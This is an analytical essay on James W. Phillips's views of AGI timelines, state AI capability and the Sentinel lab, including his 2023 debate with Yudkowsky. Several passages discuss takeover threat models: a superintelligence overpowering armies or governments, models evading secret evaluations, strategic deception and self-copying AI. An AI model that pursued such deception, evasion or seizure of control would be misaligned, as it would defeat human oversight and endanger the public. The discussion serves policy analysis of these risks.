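# James W. Phillips on AGI timelines, national security and democratic control

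## Who James W. Phillips is and what he heard in government, 2020 to 2022

James W. Phillips is a neuroscientist who advised Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, on science and technology from April 2020 to September 2022. He was a lead author of *A New National Purpose*, a report on artificial intelligence that Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, issued together in June 2023. Phillips believes that AI at least as capable as humans may arrive soon, that governments should treat it as a security matter, and that a few private companies should not control it.

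Many people hold some version of that view, but Phillips adds testimony. He says that AI researchers told his team in Downing Street, before ChatGPT made their work famous, that they were closer than public discussion suggested to building something smarter than people. How far to trust his account depends a good deal on what his job was and when he wrote it down.

### The terms

The Blair-Hague report loosely defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI able to do any intellectual task a human can. This leaves open whether the human is an average person or an expert. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human intelligence. In *Should we fear AI?* (Phillips and Yudkowsky, 2023), a conversation for the British weekly the Spectator, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described superintelligence as reaching human level and then going beyond it. He included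 the ability to predict and manipulate people as well as to do science.

Phillips does not always distinguish AGI from superintelligence. In *Mind games*, his signed article for the same magazine, Phillips (2023) wrote that the companies expected superintelligence in the short term, but the first forecast he offered in support was about "human-equivalent intelligence", which is AGI. Anyone checking his predictions against events has to ask which of the two he meant.

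Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable AI models. Compute is the computing power used to train or run those models. It matters to Phillips's argument because, as he told Yudkowsky, very large amounts of data and computation produce effects that nobody can predict. An engineer can work out how a nuclear reactor will behave from its blueprint, but no such blueprint exists for a large AI model.

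Sovereign capability means that a state has its own researchers, computers and models, and can use them without depending on a foreign company or government. Democratic control means that elected governments have the expertise, capacity and legal power to direct or limit advanced AI, so that its owners do not decide alone. A state could have sovereign capability without democratic control if, for example, it owned many computers but nobody in office understood what was running on them.

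### From the laboratory to Downing Street

Phillips earned his doctorate in neuroscience at Cambridge and won the British Neuroscience Association's prize for graduate thesis of the year, according to the Research on Research Institute's notice of a seminar he gave. He also worked at Janelia, a research campus outside Washington. He studied motor control, or how the brain directs movement, and told Yudkowsky that this had made him think hard about how intelligence interacts with the world. He came to AI as an experimental scientist who had not built the systems he would later worry about.

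Phillips got into politics through his interest in how to organise research. In 2018 he and others called in the Daily Telegraph for a British version of ARPA, the American defence agency that paid for the forerunner of the internet. People with this interest formed a small network, through which he knew Dominic Cummings slightly. Cummings had run the campaign to leave the European Union and was Johnson's chief adviser by January 2020. *Civil service needs ‘weirdos’ and HR ‘a bonfire’, says PM’s senior adviser* (Webber, 2020) reported that Cummings published a blog post that month inviting "weirdos and misfits with odd skills" to work in government. Phillips is happy to be described that way.

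His fullest account of what followed is a 2024 interview, Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*. He started at No 10 on 15 April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown and a few months after finishing his doctorate. He had never had an office job. He was a special adviser, appointed personally by politicians and outside the permanent civil service. He worked in the Policy Unit, the small group of subject leads around the prime minister, and thinks he was its first lead for science and technology. He also worked for the secretary of state. Nobody gave him much of a brief; his job was to look for things the government was missing and press for action on them. That freedom may explain how a science adviser ended up talking to AI researchers during a pandemic.

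Two pieces of work took up much of his time and shaped what he later said about AI. One was Covid testing. The rules required every test to be at least as sensitive as a laboratory PCR test, which officials put at 99 per cent. Phillips and a network of outside scientists thought speed and scale mattered just as much. They argued that a test that catches half of infections, given to everyone in the country, does far more good than a near-perfect one given to a single person. By his account, they saw this in April 2020 but couldn't get anyone to act until July. He spent a Sunday writing a 20-page paper that set out the argument and what critics would have to refute to prove it wrong. Cummings then called a meeting with the chief scientific adviser and other senior scientists, and almost everyone on the call agreed.

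Phillips concluded from this that the people with the power to change the rule lacked the expertise to judge the argument, so they fell back on official advice. They also could not hire well, because someone who does not understand a problem cannot tell what kind of specialist it needs. He called this a cascading failure. This is his own account of a dispute he won, and he also says that many civil servants did superb work. Still, the mechanism he describes is plausible and does not depend on anyone being lazy or stupid.

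The other was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), for which the Conservatives had promised £800 million in their 2019 manifesto. Government bodies normally start with a detailed plan and then look for someone to run it. Phillips and his colleagues wanted to find exceptional leaders first and leave the programmes to them, so they kept the agency's business case nearly empty. They also put a clause in the law that allows a minister to close the agency after ten years.

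Cummings left before this was complete. His time as chief adviser ended in November 2020, according to dates that a committee chair read into the UK parliamentary record. Phillips stayed until September 2022, the month Johnson left office, according to Research Professional News' *James Phillips says funding agency must be protected from Treasury ‘meddling’*. About three quarters of Phillips's service therefore came after Cummings, his patron, had left.

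### What the researchers told his team

Phillips's account of his team's conversations with AI researchers is the opening paragraph of an article he published in the Spectator on 28 October 2023. He wrote that during his time in No 10, his team often spoke with researchers at the forefront of AI and grew more and more worried by what they heard. By his account, researchers at technology companies believed they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was saying in public. Some were frightened of what they were making. They did not know how to control it, their systems did things they could neither understand nor predict, and they realised that the result might be very dangerous.

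Phillips doesn't name any researchers or companies, and the only dates he gives are those of his own time in office. He also doesn't say how many people the team spoke to, what share of them were afraid, or whether anyone took the warning to Johnson. During the dispute over testing, he had written out his case in a form that experts could criticise, but the article doesn't mention a similar paper on AI.

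The remaining evidence shows what some people believed. Researchers can sincerely misjudge how near they are to a goal, and people who work very hard on something have strong reasons to think it very important. Those willing to talk frankly to the prime minister's staff may also have been more anxious than their colleagues. But they had commercial reasons to keep quiet, so a private admission that they could not control their own systems is stronger evidence than the same statement in a press release.

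Phillips published his recollection in October 2023, when ChatGPT was almost a year old and the same article could quote the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI giving rough dates in public. This makes the private conversations easier to believe but less revealing, because a reader could by then have learned much the same from the companies themselves. Phillips was also writing to persuade, since the British government's first AI safety summit was days away and he wanted it to lead to tougher regulation. His recollection is much weaker evidence than a note written in 2021 would be.

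In the Statecraft interview, his longest account of those years, Phillips talks at length about testing, ARIA, universities and the planning system, but AI risk does not come up. He cites DeepMind as an example of a well-run research organisation, and mentions its head, Demis Hassabis, as someone who might one day judge how ARIA had done. The omission is weak evidence, since the interviewer was asking about research agencies and the pandemic, but it means the interview does not corroborate the Spectator paragraph.

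Cummings gives Phillips's story some indirect support. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dominic Cummings*, that he wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in No 10 to make the point that people should be paying attention, and that colleagues in 2019 and 2020 thought this extremely eccentric. He had also brought in specialists in data science and AI. The New Statesman reported that in March 2020 he consulted Hassabis, the head of a frontier lab, though about the pandemic. So Phillips joined a group of people who followed AI closely and could reach its leading figures. That makes his story fairly likely, but doesn't confirm any particular conversation in it.

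The same circle was thinking about AGI as a source of power over other countries. In June 2021, seven months after leaving Downing Street and about seventeen months before ChatGPT's release, Cummings discussed what a state with AGI could do to others. He later raised a related worry with Patel, asking how much of Europe would have independent capabilities in twenty years and how much would only be able to choose between buying American and buying Chinese. That is roughly the case for sovereign capability. Cummings has strong and distinctive opinions, and his remarks show what people around Phillips were discussing rather than Phillips's own position.

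### The Guardian interview of May 2023

Phillips had criticised the government's handling of AI some months before the Spectator article, in an interview with the Guardian in May 2023. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Rishi Sunak, by then prime minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May that year. Phillips told the newspaper that officials were less worried about the technology than people in the industry were in private, and that three to four years had been lost. He wanted the state to have its own research arm, staffed by people who had built the technology.

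The first of these claims is an impression, but he repeated it more pointedly that July, when he told Yudkowsky that senior government science advisers did not seem to grasp the end goal of a company like OpenAI. He was not sure whether the companies had deliberately stopped talking about it or the press had failed to explain it. Cummings's experience with the T-shirt is consistent with the claim, as is his remark to Patel that the intelligence agencies could find out a great deal about Chinese AI but that "no one cares about it".

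Cummings also tells a story that illustrates the gap Phillips had in mind. In the summer of 2020 he took a young neuroscientist who had worked at Janelia to a meeting on biosecurity. He calls him James, and this is evidently Phillips. Officials assured Cummings that the dangers he was asking about were science fiction, or ten years off. When Cummings asked James for his opinion at the end, James said he had personally done pretty much all of it in the laboratory within the last two or three years. Cummings tells the story to make officials look foolish, so it warrants some skepticism. But it does explain why Phillips puts so much weight on having people present at meetings who have done the work themselves.

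Phillips's criticism about the lost years is more awkward for him. The three to four years before May 2023 began between May 2019 and May 2020, and he was in Downing Street for most of that time. If Britain wasted those years, it wasted many of them while he was the prime minister's adviser on science and technology. In partial defence, he told Statecraft that nobody gets anything done in government alone and that the pandemic made it very hard to build alliances. Covid also took up most of his first year. Even so, his criticism is partly a criticism of the government he served.

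If officials without technical knowledge can neither weigh a warning nor recruit someone who can, as the testing episode suggests, the state needs people who know the subject at first hand. But nearly everyone with that knowledge of AI gained it at the frontier labs, and a state that hires them also takes on their friendships and assumptions. Phillips himself fears that the companies will end up writing their own rules. I suspect he thinks a government with no experts would be easier to capture than one that hires from the labs. That is fair, but it doesn't remove the problem of hiring from them.

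### What he has put on record

Phillips has definite views on AI but has published little about it under his own name: a newsletter, the co-written 2023 report, the conversation with Yudkowsky, the signed Spectator article, and some interviews and social media posts.

These sources differ in how much they reveal about what Phillips thinks. The signed article is the best guide, since he chose the argument and is responsible for every line. The conversation is the next best, but the Spectator edited the transcript and Phillips spent much of the time asking questions. He asked Yudkowsky why a superintelligence would kill everyone, for example, which doesn't mean he thinks it would. Interviews depend on what the journalist asked and chose to print.

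The Blair-Hague report is the longest and most detailed of these texts, but the hardest to use as evidence of Phillips's own views. It has four authors, and two politicians presented it as their own joint report. Any sentence may be Phillips's idea, a colleague's that he was content to accept, or a compromise that none of them would have written alone. His name on it shows that he accepted the report as a whole. It is safest to count a proposal as his when he also makes it elsewhere in his own voice, as he did when he argued to Yudkowsky for a shared international laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre, and said that the report had outlined it.

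## The 2023 case for democratic control of AGI

Phillips first set out his case in a newsletter paper, *Securing Liberal Democratic Control of AGI through UK Leadership*. It had appeared by 21 March 2023, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted it in issue 321 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2023). Clark credits the paper to Phillips alone. Phillips also wrote a sequel answering comments in the first half of that year.

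The paper states, "Within this decade, we may build Artificial General Intelligence". The word "may" commits Phillips to little more than the view that this is a real possibility. By AGI, he meant AI that can do most of the cognitive labour a human can do. That is an easier test than the one in the Blair-Hague report, which requires AGI to manage any intellectual task. A system that could do nearly all office work but couldn't design a good experiment might pass the test Phillips used in March and fail the one he put his name to in June.

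Phillips wrote that "agentic" forms of AGI, which pursue goals instead of just answering questions, might threaten our security and even our existence. He called the current path towards AGI "inherently unsafe", without qualification. Clark took him to be worried that Western governments were ceding control of AGI to a few American-owned companies; a foreign army was not the main threat he had in mind.

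Phillips asked Britain to buy public supercomputers comparable to those of the leading American labs, take advice from people in frontier technology instead of "legacy academic" experts, and build an elite public research laboratory under a leader with technical and entrepreneurial skill. As evidence that the state had fallen behind, he noted that the British public sector had fewer than 1,000 top-specification AI chips, shared across every field of science, while OpenAI was using at least 25 times that capacity to train one model.

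Clark, a co-founder of one of the companies in question, thought the proposals sensible and said any country could adopt them. A little surprisingly, he agreed that the companies had too much freedom. He also warned that when private groups acquire hard political power, the result is either messy revolution or a wild overreaction by the state.

On 13 June, Blair and Hague issued a report that greatly expanded all three proposals. Phillips wrote it with Benedict Macon-Cooney, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth. They asked for 30,000 AI chips instead of the 3,000 the government planned, urged ministers to dissolve the AI Council (an existing advisory body), and proposed a laboratory they called Sentinel. Phillips had already argued for this programme under his own name, so the core of the report can be attributed to him.

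### Why the companies should not decide alone

Blair and Hague accept that many of the main AI companies have acted very responsibly, but they argue, for three reasons, that a government can't plan on this lasting.

One is competition, which they say keeps safety from being the priority. This claim is about incentives, so it can hold even if every executive is conscientious. A lab that stops for six months of testing may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. The argument is weaker for failures that hurt customers, because those usually hurt the company too, and stronger for harms that fall on everyone else. It also applies to governments, since a state laboratory racing a rival state would face much the same pressure.

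They also fear that companies controlling advanced AI could become more powerful than any private organisation in history, and perhaps more powerful than the state. They don't explain how, but the likeliest route is the automation of cognitive labour, which they describe elsewhere in the report. If a few firms supplied most of the cognitive work that people are now paid to do, ministers might depend on those firms to run the tax system or the army, and would find it hard to refuse their demands. Clark had made a similar point in March, when he called GPT-4 "hard power politics rendered via computation".

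The remaining reason is that a government cannot regulate something it does not understand and cannot predict. This is the best supported of the three because readers can check the examples. According to the report, official advisers missed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and its use in those models until ChatGPT was headline news. The most recent AI strategies of the government, Cambridge University and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, contained little or nothing about AGI or language models. The report also mentions private warnings from people in industry, which match what Phillips says his Downing Street team heard, though he is not an independent source on his own experience.

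The Turing's director, Sir Adrian Smith, called the criticism of his institute "ill-informed". He told Times Higher Education that the Tony Blair Institute, which published the report, had not sought a wide range of opinions, and pointed to the Turing's work applying AI to national problems. That may be a good defence of the institute's usefulness, but it doesn't answer the charge that the institute failed to foresee language models.

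Competition alone would justify stricter safety law, and excessive corporate power would justify breaking companies up. Only the government's inability to judge what the labs are doing directly justifies a public laboratory, because without that knowledge it can't enforce a safety law or decide which company has grown too strong. Blair and Hague therefore conclude that the state needs its own capability to balance private power and regulate it, though they would leave the companies in business.

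### Timing and the growth of compute

Phillips's own paper names a decade, but the co-written report gives no date for AGI. Blair and Hague argue that nobody can make precise predictions about AI, so ministers should rehearse several possible futures rather than become absorbed in trying to predict one. They suggest wargames, scenario planning and "backcasting", which means picking an outcome and working backwards to the decisions that would lead to it. One model is Finland, where leaders from government, business and other organisations spend a month together on exercises such as simulated crises. The report also warns against "inflexibility discounts", the money a government saves by signing a long contract or by buying what it could rent, because they are a poor bargain if the technology then changes.

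This advice is sensible, and it also protects the authors from being proved wrong about a date. But they still need a reason for urgency, and the reason they give is compute.

They estimate that the compute used in leading training runs doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, it would double 20 times in ten years, so a model trained in 2033 would use about a million times as much compute as one trained in 2023. They add that this growth is unlikely to hold fully, and fall back on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. Five doublings in a decade would make today's models 32 times cheaper to train.

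The millionfold increase includes both cheaper computing and bigger budgets, while the 32-fold increase includes only cheaper computing. Dividing the first by the second leaves a factor of 32,768, which would have to come mostly from spending. The report puts the cost of training runs like OpenAI's at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if a run cost only $100 million in 2023, its successor in 2033 would cost about $3.3 trillion, roughly the size of the British economy in 2023. Unless chips improve much faster than Moore's law, the doubling has to slow well before then.

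The report's own example also suggests a slower pace. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, used about 200 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Doubling every six months would have multiplied compute by about 4,000 over those six years, whereas a factor of 200 implies a doubling about every nine months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, also finds that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. Training compute can grow faster than machine performance because developers can also train for longer. Still, doubling every nine months would multiply compute by about 10,000 in a decade, which is an enormous change but a hundredth of the headline figure.

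Blair and Hague acknowledge that more compute may not produce AGI. They write that large language models may not be the path to it, or may first need fundamental advances in algorithms. The arithmetic on compute therefore supports preparing for rapid change but gives little reason to expect AGI by any particular year. To predict AGI "this decade" from it, Phillips must also assume that capability will keep rising with compute until it reaches human level.

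The growth in compute is a bigger problem for the British government's plans. Those plans would have given the state about as much compute in 2026 as OpenAI needed to train GPT-4 in 2022, spread over many uses. In those four years, the largest training runs would have grown 256 times at the report's rate, or about 40 times at the slower one.

### Sentinel

Sentinel was to be a national laboratory to test, understand and control advanced AI. Blair and Hague gave it three objectives. It would develop ways to examine and contain the most capable models while working out how to regulate them. It would keep Britain and its partners close to the cutting edge, so that they had advice they could trust. It would also support several approaches to AI, particularly algorithms that people can interpret and control, because companies were concentrating on whatever sold best. Some of its tests would stay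 secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model on them and the model might then evade scrutiny.

The report's boldest idea is that Sentinel's advisory work could include assessing when superintelligence was likely within two years, and then helping to coordinate a slowdown. The proposal doesn't specify who would order the slowdown, which companies would have to obey or what would end it. It also relies on a forecast, which is in tension with the advice to ministers not to chase forecasts. The two may be compatible, because experts who can inspect the newest models should be able to look two years ahead more easily than outsiders can look ten. The standard is still demanding, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Taskforce) only calls AGI plausible "in the coming years".

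The plan depends on the laboratory having access to companies' models. Blair and Hague suggested that companies might pledge to share their code and other details, or that the law might eventually require them to. Participating governments could also refuse to buy powerful models that Sentinel had not evaluated. Relying on goodwill is risky because companies can refuse access. In September 2026, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute.

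The report sets four "red lines" for Sentinel and predicts that Sentinel will fail if the government crosses them. Sentinel must have enough money to work at the cutting edge, the same freedom of action as ARIA, and a technical expert as its leader, perhaps the head of a frontier lab. It must also have strong information security, both to keep dangerous models from hostile actors and to contain systems that might be dangerous in themselves. Phillips had wanted much the same freedom and an exceptional leader for ARIA while he was in government.

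Blair and Hague would rather have no laboratory than one too small to matter globally. DeepMind spent about £1 billion a year before it merged with Google's other AI researchers. The AI Taskforce had £100 million in total, about a tenth of DeepMind's annual spending. The report estimates that the British government invests £200 million to £300 million a year in AI, just over 1 per cent of its research budget. It gives no cost for Sentinel, but the comparison with DeepMind suggests about £1 billion a year. Part of that would come from winding down the Turing's AI work. The report calls for new money on the scale of HS2, Britain's high-speed railway, for its wider programme.

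The laboratory would start in Britain and invite other countries to join. The report compares it loosely to CERN and proposes that within five years it become the "brain" of an international regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Research and inspection are normally separate jobs, but the report combines them under the slogan "regulation is research; research is regulation," on the grounds that nobody yet knows what an AI inspector should measure.

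That is persuasive, but the nuclear comparison is imperfect because inspectors can count uranium, whereas anyone who steals a trained model can copy it. The closest thing AI has to uranium is compute, and the report proposes ways to track it. Labs would report training runs above a certain size, and companies that rent out very large amounts of compute would have to check who their customers are, as banks do.

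### China and the United Nations

Blair and Hague discuss China mainly as a country to negotiate with. They assume no government wants AI with significant uncontrollable risks. They say the Chinese Communist Party wants AI it can control, though sometimes for very different reasons from Britain's. They argue that Britain should deal with China directly, as it does on climate change. They would begin with a loose, unenforceable statement of principles. One early agreement might commit every nuclear power to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

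They also wanted Britain to use its permanent seat on the Security Council to push for a new UN framework or treaty limited to the most urgent dangers. They thought the secretary-general's existing proposals were too broad because they also covered matters such as internet access. Negotiators would discuss autonomous weapons and the use of AI in laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. They would also consider banning some capabilities outright, including strategic deception and AI that copies itself without human help. The report says that highly capable agents may prove too dangerous to develop at all. Phillips had written something similar in March.

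States can easily sign an unenforceable statement because it doesn't require them to give anything up, but a ban on agents would be a major sacrifice for any state that expected to lead in them. The report recommends that governments start working out how to enforce such bans, but it doesn't explain why China or the United States would accept one.

The paper gives less space to rivalry with authoritarian states than to corporate power. Its three reasons for public capability include no mention of a foreign government. It describes hostile actors as people who might steal or misuse a model, and treats China's lead in industrial robots as an economic problem. The dependence that worries Blair and Hague most is on American companies, because British AI relied so heavily on Google DeepMind. Phillips said more about China when he spoke to Yudkowsky that July.

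### Would state control stay democratic?

If AI can make a company stronger than the state, it can presumably also make a government stronger than its voters. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Suppose that DARPA, the American agency whose earlier form inspired ARIA, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army, the superintelligence can defeat it, and if Congress orders the agency to give up control, the agency can refuse. Democracy then survives only if whoever controls the system allows it to.

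Forethought's *AGI and World Government* similarly argues that if progress becomes fast enough, the first project to build AGI will decide what happens next, including whether to give power back. A reader replied to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* that a coup would be out of character for DARPA, which would probably hand control to the government. That may be true of DARPA, but a president or prime minister would then hold the same power.

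Phillips's proposals are open to a milder form of this objection, though these critics are not addressing him and their scenario is extreme. In the Blair and Hague report, the head of the AI Taskforce answers directly to the prime minister and is protected from the Treasury and normal Whitehall procedure. Sentinel's leader would have similar freedom. Phillips's wish for this is understandable after his experience with Covid testing. But slow procedures can also be checks, and the plan for Sentinel doesn't replace them with a parliamentary committee or court. The report calls it critical to engage the public, but offers little on how the public could refuse. The Ash Center's *AGI and Democracy* (2024) goes further and asks for a "democratic greenlight" for AGI as well as guardrails around it.

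The report's text allows a reply. Sentinel is meant to understand the most capable systems, and not to push capabilities further unless safety also improves. A laboratory that keeps to this rule would not be the first to build a superintelligence. Private labs would carry on, so the state would have no monopoly. Foreign governments with their own scientists inside Sentinel would be well placed to notice a British minister misusing it. A ban on highly capable agents would also remove the kind of system that a would-be dictator needs most.

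Parts of this case are fragile. Britain was to launch Sentinel without waiting for partners, so for a time there might be no foreigners involved who could notice a problem. Staying close to the frontier requires many of the same people and machines as advancing it. Companies and the state can check each other only while they are roughly matched, and Forethought worries that one project could suddenly pull ahead.

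Phillips could add that the same objection applies even more strongly to the companies. A chief executive who controlled a superintelligence would be as hard to stop as a general, and voters never chose the chief executive. That is a good reason to prefer an elected government if somebody must hold such a system. But the government wouldn't be safe either, because elections restrain a government only while it can still lose one. The best protection in the report is therefore the two-year warning, which would let governments slow the work before anyone had a system that could overrule them, though this is the least detailed part of the plan.

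## The debate with Yudkowsky and the call for regulation, July to October 2023

A month after the Blair-Hague report came out, Phillips debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought plans like it fell far short and wanted governments to stop the development of advanced AI altogether. The Spectator published an edited transcript of their conversation on 15 July 2023.

### What they agreed on

Yudkowsky argued that engineers normally learn from their failures, but a small mistake with an AI much smarter than people would kill everyone before anyone could correct it. He said developers grow AI systems more than they build them and have no idea what goes on inside, so they don't know how to make one want to keep people alive. Such a system might kill people without hating them, as a side effect of something else. In his example, a system that copies itself builds so many fusion power plants that the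 waste heat boils the oceans.

Phillips accepted the premise, calling it "the critical point" that nobody knows how to align a machine with human values. He mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the world into them. Yudkowsky thought this too simple. He said nobody could give a system the goal of making paperclips even on purpose, so it would end up with some such goal by accident. He also expected the fatal system to be an experimental one inside a research lab, probably one that had not been deployed. If he is right about that, a safety check before release would come too late.

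When Phillips asked how confident he was that everyone would die, Yudkowsky said about 99 per cent, assuming that the technology was remotely like today's, the heads of major labs denied that any problem could exist, and nobody changed course. The assumption about denial was already doubtful. Miotti and Wasil (2023) point out in *Taking control* that the chief executives of the three leading AI companies had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that they continued their work after signing it.

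He was much less sure about timing. He guessed at "another five years", but later said he couldn't tell whether doom was three years away or fifteen. As evidence of fast progress, he cited the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 had passed a test of common sense that Yann LeCun of Meta, a leading sceptic, had said even "GPT5000" would fail. The magazine added a note that GPT-4 came out a year after GPT-3. The Australian edition, *We need to be terrified for our lives* (Phillips and Yudkowsky, 2023), kept the one-year gap but moved GPT-3's release from 2020 to 2022. The real gap was nearly three years, so progress was impressive but much slower than readers of either edition would have thought.

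### Why Phillips rejected a shutdown

Phillips called a shutdown "not a position that we could get to". He was making a claim about politics and did not argue that stopping would be wrong if governments could manage it. He asked what event might make a shutdown plausible, since he thinks events drive politics more than reason does. Yudkowsky suggested a model that openly showed a desire to kill people, or a minor disaster that people survived, but he didn't expect either to save humanity.

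A halt may have been less unthinkable in Britain than Phillips supposed. Miotti and Wasil cite a YouGov poll in which 74 per cent of British respondents wanted the government to prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". Their campaign group, Control AI, commissioned the poll, and agreeing with a pollster commits respondents to nothing. Still, a minister who proposed a halt would not clearly have been defying voters.

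The difficulty is greater abroad. Phillips told Yudkowsky that the national security world doesn't think of OpenAI as the main threat, because "they think about China". He was reporting this view without endorsing it, and his own paper that March had been more concerned with American-owned companies.

Yudkowsky answered that China had, if anything, been more active than the United States in regulating AI, and had never said it would drive ahead regardless. That may show China would be willing to stop, but Phillips's objection was about verification. If both countries agreed to a halt, each would have to be very sure that the other wasn't carrying on in a secret laboratory, because a country that kept its word could lose everything to one that cheated. Phillips didn't see how either could be sure. He pointed to Covid as an example of how hard it is to check anything in China, and said the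 two governments were barely speaking.

He preferred a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, with transparency on both sides, where countries would jointly fund algorithms that people can interpret. He cited the Blair-Hague report for this, but the report invited only allied countries to join Sentinel and suggested no more than a loose agreement on principles with China. By July Phillips was talking as if China might be a member of the shared laboratory.

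A shared laboratory doesn't solve the verification problem either. Chinese scientists could watch everything that happened in the building without learning about a secret project in Nevada. Phillips's plan has the advantage of requiring less trust, because a country that joins can keep its own programme and so loses little if its partner cheats. But the race then continues outside the laboratory, and the race is a large part of what worries him.

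Yudkowsky asked what would happen under his plan if the great powers agreed to stop, but North Korea refused and stole a shipment of AI chips. The coalition might then have to launch a conventional strike on a North Korean data centre. Phillips and Yudkowsky didn't discuss whether anyone would order such an attack on a country with nuclear weapons. If nobody believed the threat, it wouldn't deter countries from breaking the treaty.

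### Learning in time

Phillips replied that people who talk of pre-emptive strikes assume researchers will learn nothing about making superintelligence safe until somebody has built one, and that researchers might learn a lot before then. Yudkowsky compared the problem to early aviation, in which people had to crash some prototypes before a plane really flew, but said that this time the whole human species is on board the prototype.

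Their real disagreement is over whether lessons from weaker systems will hold for much stronger ones. Phillips is surely right that researchers can learn something from weaker systems. Yudkowsky gave no argument against this, only that it would be too much to expect researchers to get everything right first time. But Phillips also thinks that nobody can predict what larger models will do, and the less predictable a new model is, the less researchers can learn about it from earlier ones. His preference for interpretable algorithms is a partial answer, since researchers could then examine a new system directly instead of guessing from the last one. But someone would have to invent such algorithms, and they would have to be good enough that people use them.

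Yudkowsky doubted that governments could do this work. He said he wouldn't ask them to align AI because he didn't think even the private labs could, whereas backing off and making everyone else back off was at least simple. This is a serious objection to a public laboratory, because if the problem is too hard for the best-funded researchers in the world, moving it to the public sector won't solve it. Phillips's best reply is that companies have little commercial reason to look for safer kinds of algorithm, so nobody yet knows how hard the problem is.

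### Intelligence and power

Phillips also questioned whether a superintelligence could take over simply by being clever. He said that power in an army depends on who trusts whom and who has physical access to what. Many institutions contain people smarter than those in charge, and they don't automatically win.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody gave early humans the sharpest claws. They worked out how to make better weapons themselves, and he argued that an AI that thinks far faster than people wouldn't wait for us to give it anything. He also argued that large groups often combine their intelligence badly, citing Garry Kasparov's win in an online chess match against about 30,000 people coordinated by four grandmasters.

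Phillips objected that these were still examples of intelligence. He could have made this objection more strongly about chess, which gives both sides the same pieces and so removes the inequality he was talking about. Early humans are a better example, because they started with few physical advantages and did come to dominate other animals. But that took them a very long time, and Phillips argued that a machine would also have to learn about the world by trying things in it, which people could notice. Yudkowsky said people would notice only while they still knew where the machine was and what it was doing.

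Phillips seems to be right that intelligence doesn't bring immediate control, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because people may hand over control themselves. A company that can cut its costs by letting an AI run its accounts or factories has a strong incentive to do so, whether or not the AI is scheming to gain access. Phillips himself warned in October about AI that could interact with the world "without restrictions and oversight".

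By the end of the debate, Phillips and Yudkowsky agreed more on practical measures than their tone suggests. In his one-minute pitch to a prime minister or president, Yudkowsky asked for an international alliance, tracking of all AI work, and licensed, monitored data centres. The Blair-Hague report had proposed some similar monitoring. Yudkowsky would use such powers to stop AI work, while Phillips wanted an approach that worked within "political reality" and kept the benefits of AI, which he thought had a strong chance of being huge.

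### The October article and its forecasts

In his Spectator article of 28 October, Phillips based his call for regulation on what the companies expected. He reported that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind expected some form of human-equivalent intelligence in the next decade, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI expected it in 2030 or 2031. Phillips gave no date of his own. He said that both men might be wrong, but that their predictions had usually been right so far.

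Hassabis had been more tentative than this suggests. Fortune (2023) quoted him telling a conference in May that very general systems "could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away". If Phillips had that remark in mind, he presented a possibility as a certainty. Altman's dates may come from Joe Rogan's podcast, where he discussed how long superintelligence would take, according to a social media post that The AI Daily Brief reproduced that October. In that case, one forecast is about AGI and the other is about superintelligence.

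To his credit, Phillips didn't pick the most dramatic forecasts he could find. Miotti and Wasil cite an August 2023 podcast in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said human-level intelligence could emerge within two to three years. Phillips quoted Amodei on biological weapons but left out that forecast. Neither of the two forecasts he used has reached its deadline yet.

His claim about the companies' record is weaker. He gave no examples of predictions that came true, and Yudkowsky had told him in July that nobody predicted what GPT-4 would be able to do. One can foresee the general direction of progress without foreseeing what any one model can do, but predicting a date for superintelligence requires something closer to predicting a particular model's abilities. Lab leaders also raise money by promising that superintelligence is near.

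Even so, Phillips wrote about "when (rather than 'if')" companies achieve superintelligence. That is much more confident than the "may" he had applied to AGI in March, though it puts no limit on how long superintelligence could take.

### What he wanted the government to do

He wrote that the government should make sure the next generation of AI doesn't reach the public without a proper audit of the risks, and should set up an independent body to carry out that audit. He also wrote that the AI Taskforce should argue for physical security around advanced models. He put forward two larger ideas more cautiously: the government "could" promote a cap on the compute used to train models, and "one suggestion" was for it to control AI development through an international laboratory.

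Phillips had two complaints about the companies' own tests, which they call "evals". The companies choose the testers, so they are "marking their own homework", and the tests take place only once a model exists, so they do nothing to slow the race. An independent auditor would solve the first problem but not the second, because an audit before release also examines a finished model. If Yudkowsky is right that systems still inside the lab pose the greatest danger, only two of the measures on Phillips's list, the cap and the laboratory, act early enough.

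Miotti and Wasil proposed a stricter rule in a paper for the same summit. Before developing a powerful system, companies would have to give evidence that it was safe, and regulators would no longer have to prove it dangerous. Miotti and Wasil admit that experts don't know how to provide such evidence. Until they do, the rule would work as a ban, which Phillips had told Yudkowsky was unachievable. Phillips didn't say who would carry the burden of proof in his audits, though most models will pass if auditors must prove danger and possibly none will if companies must prove safety.

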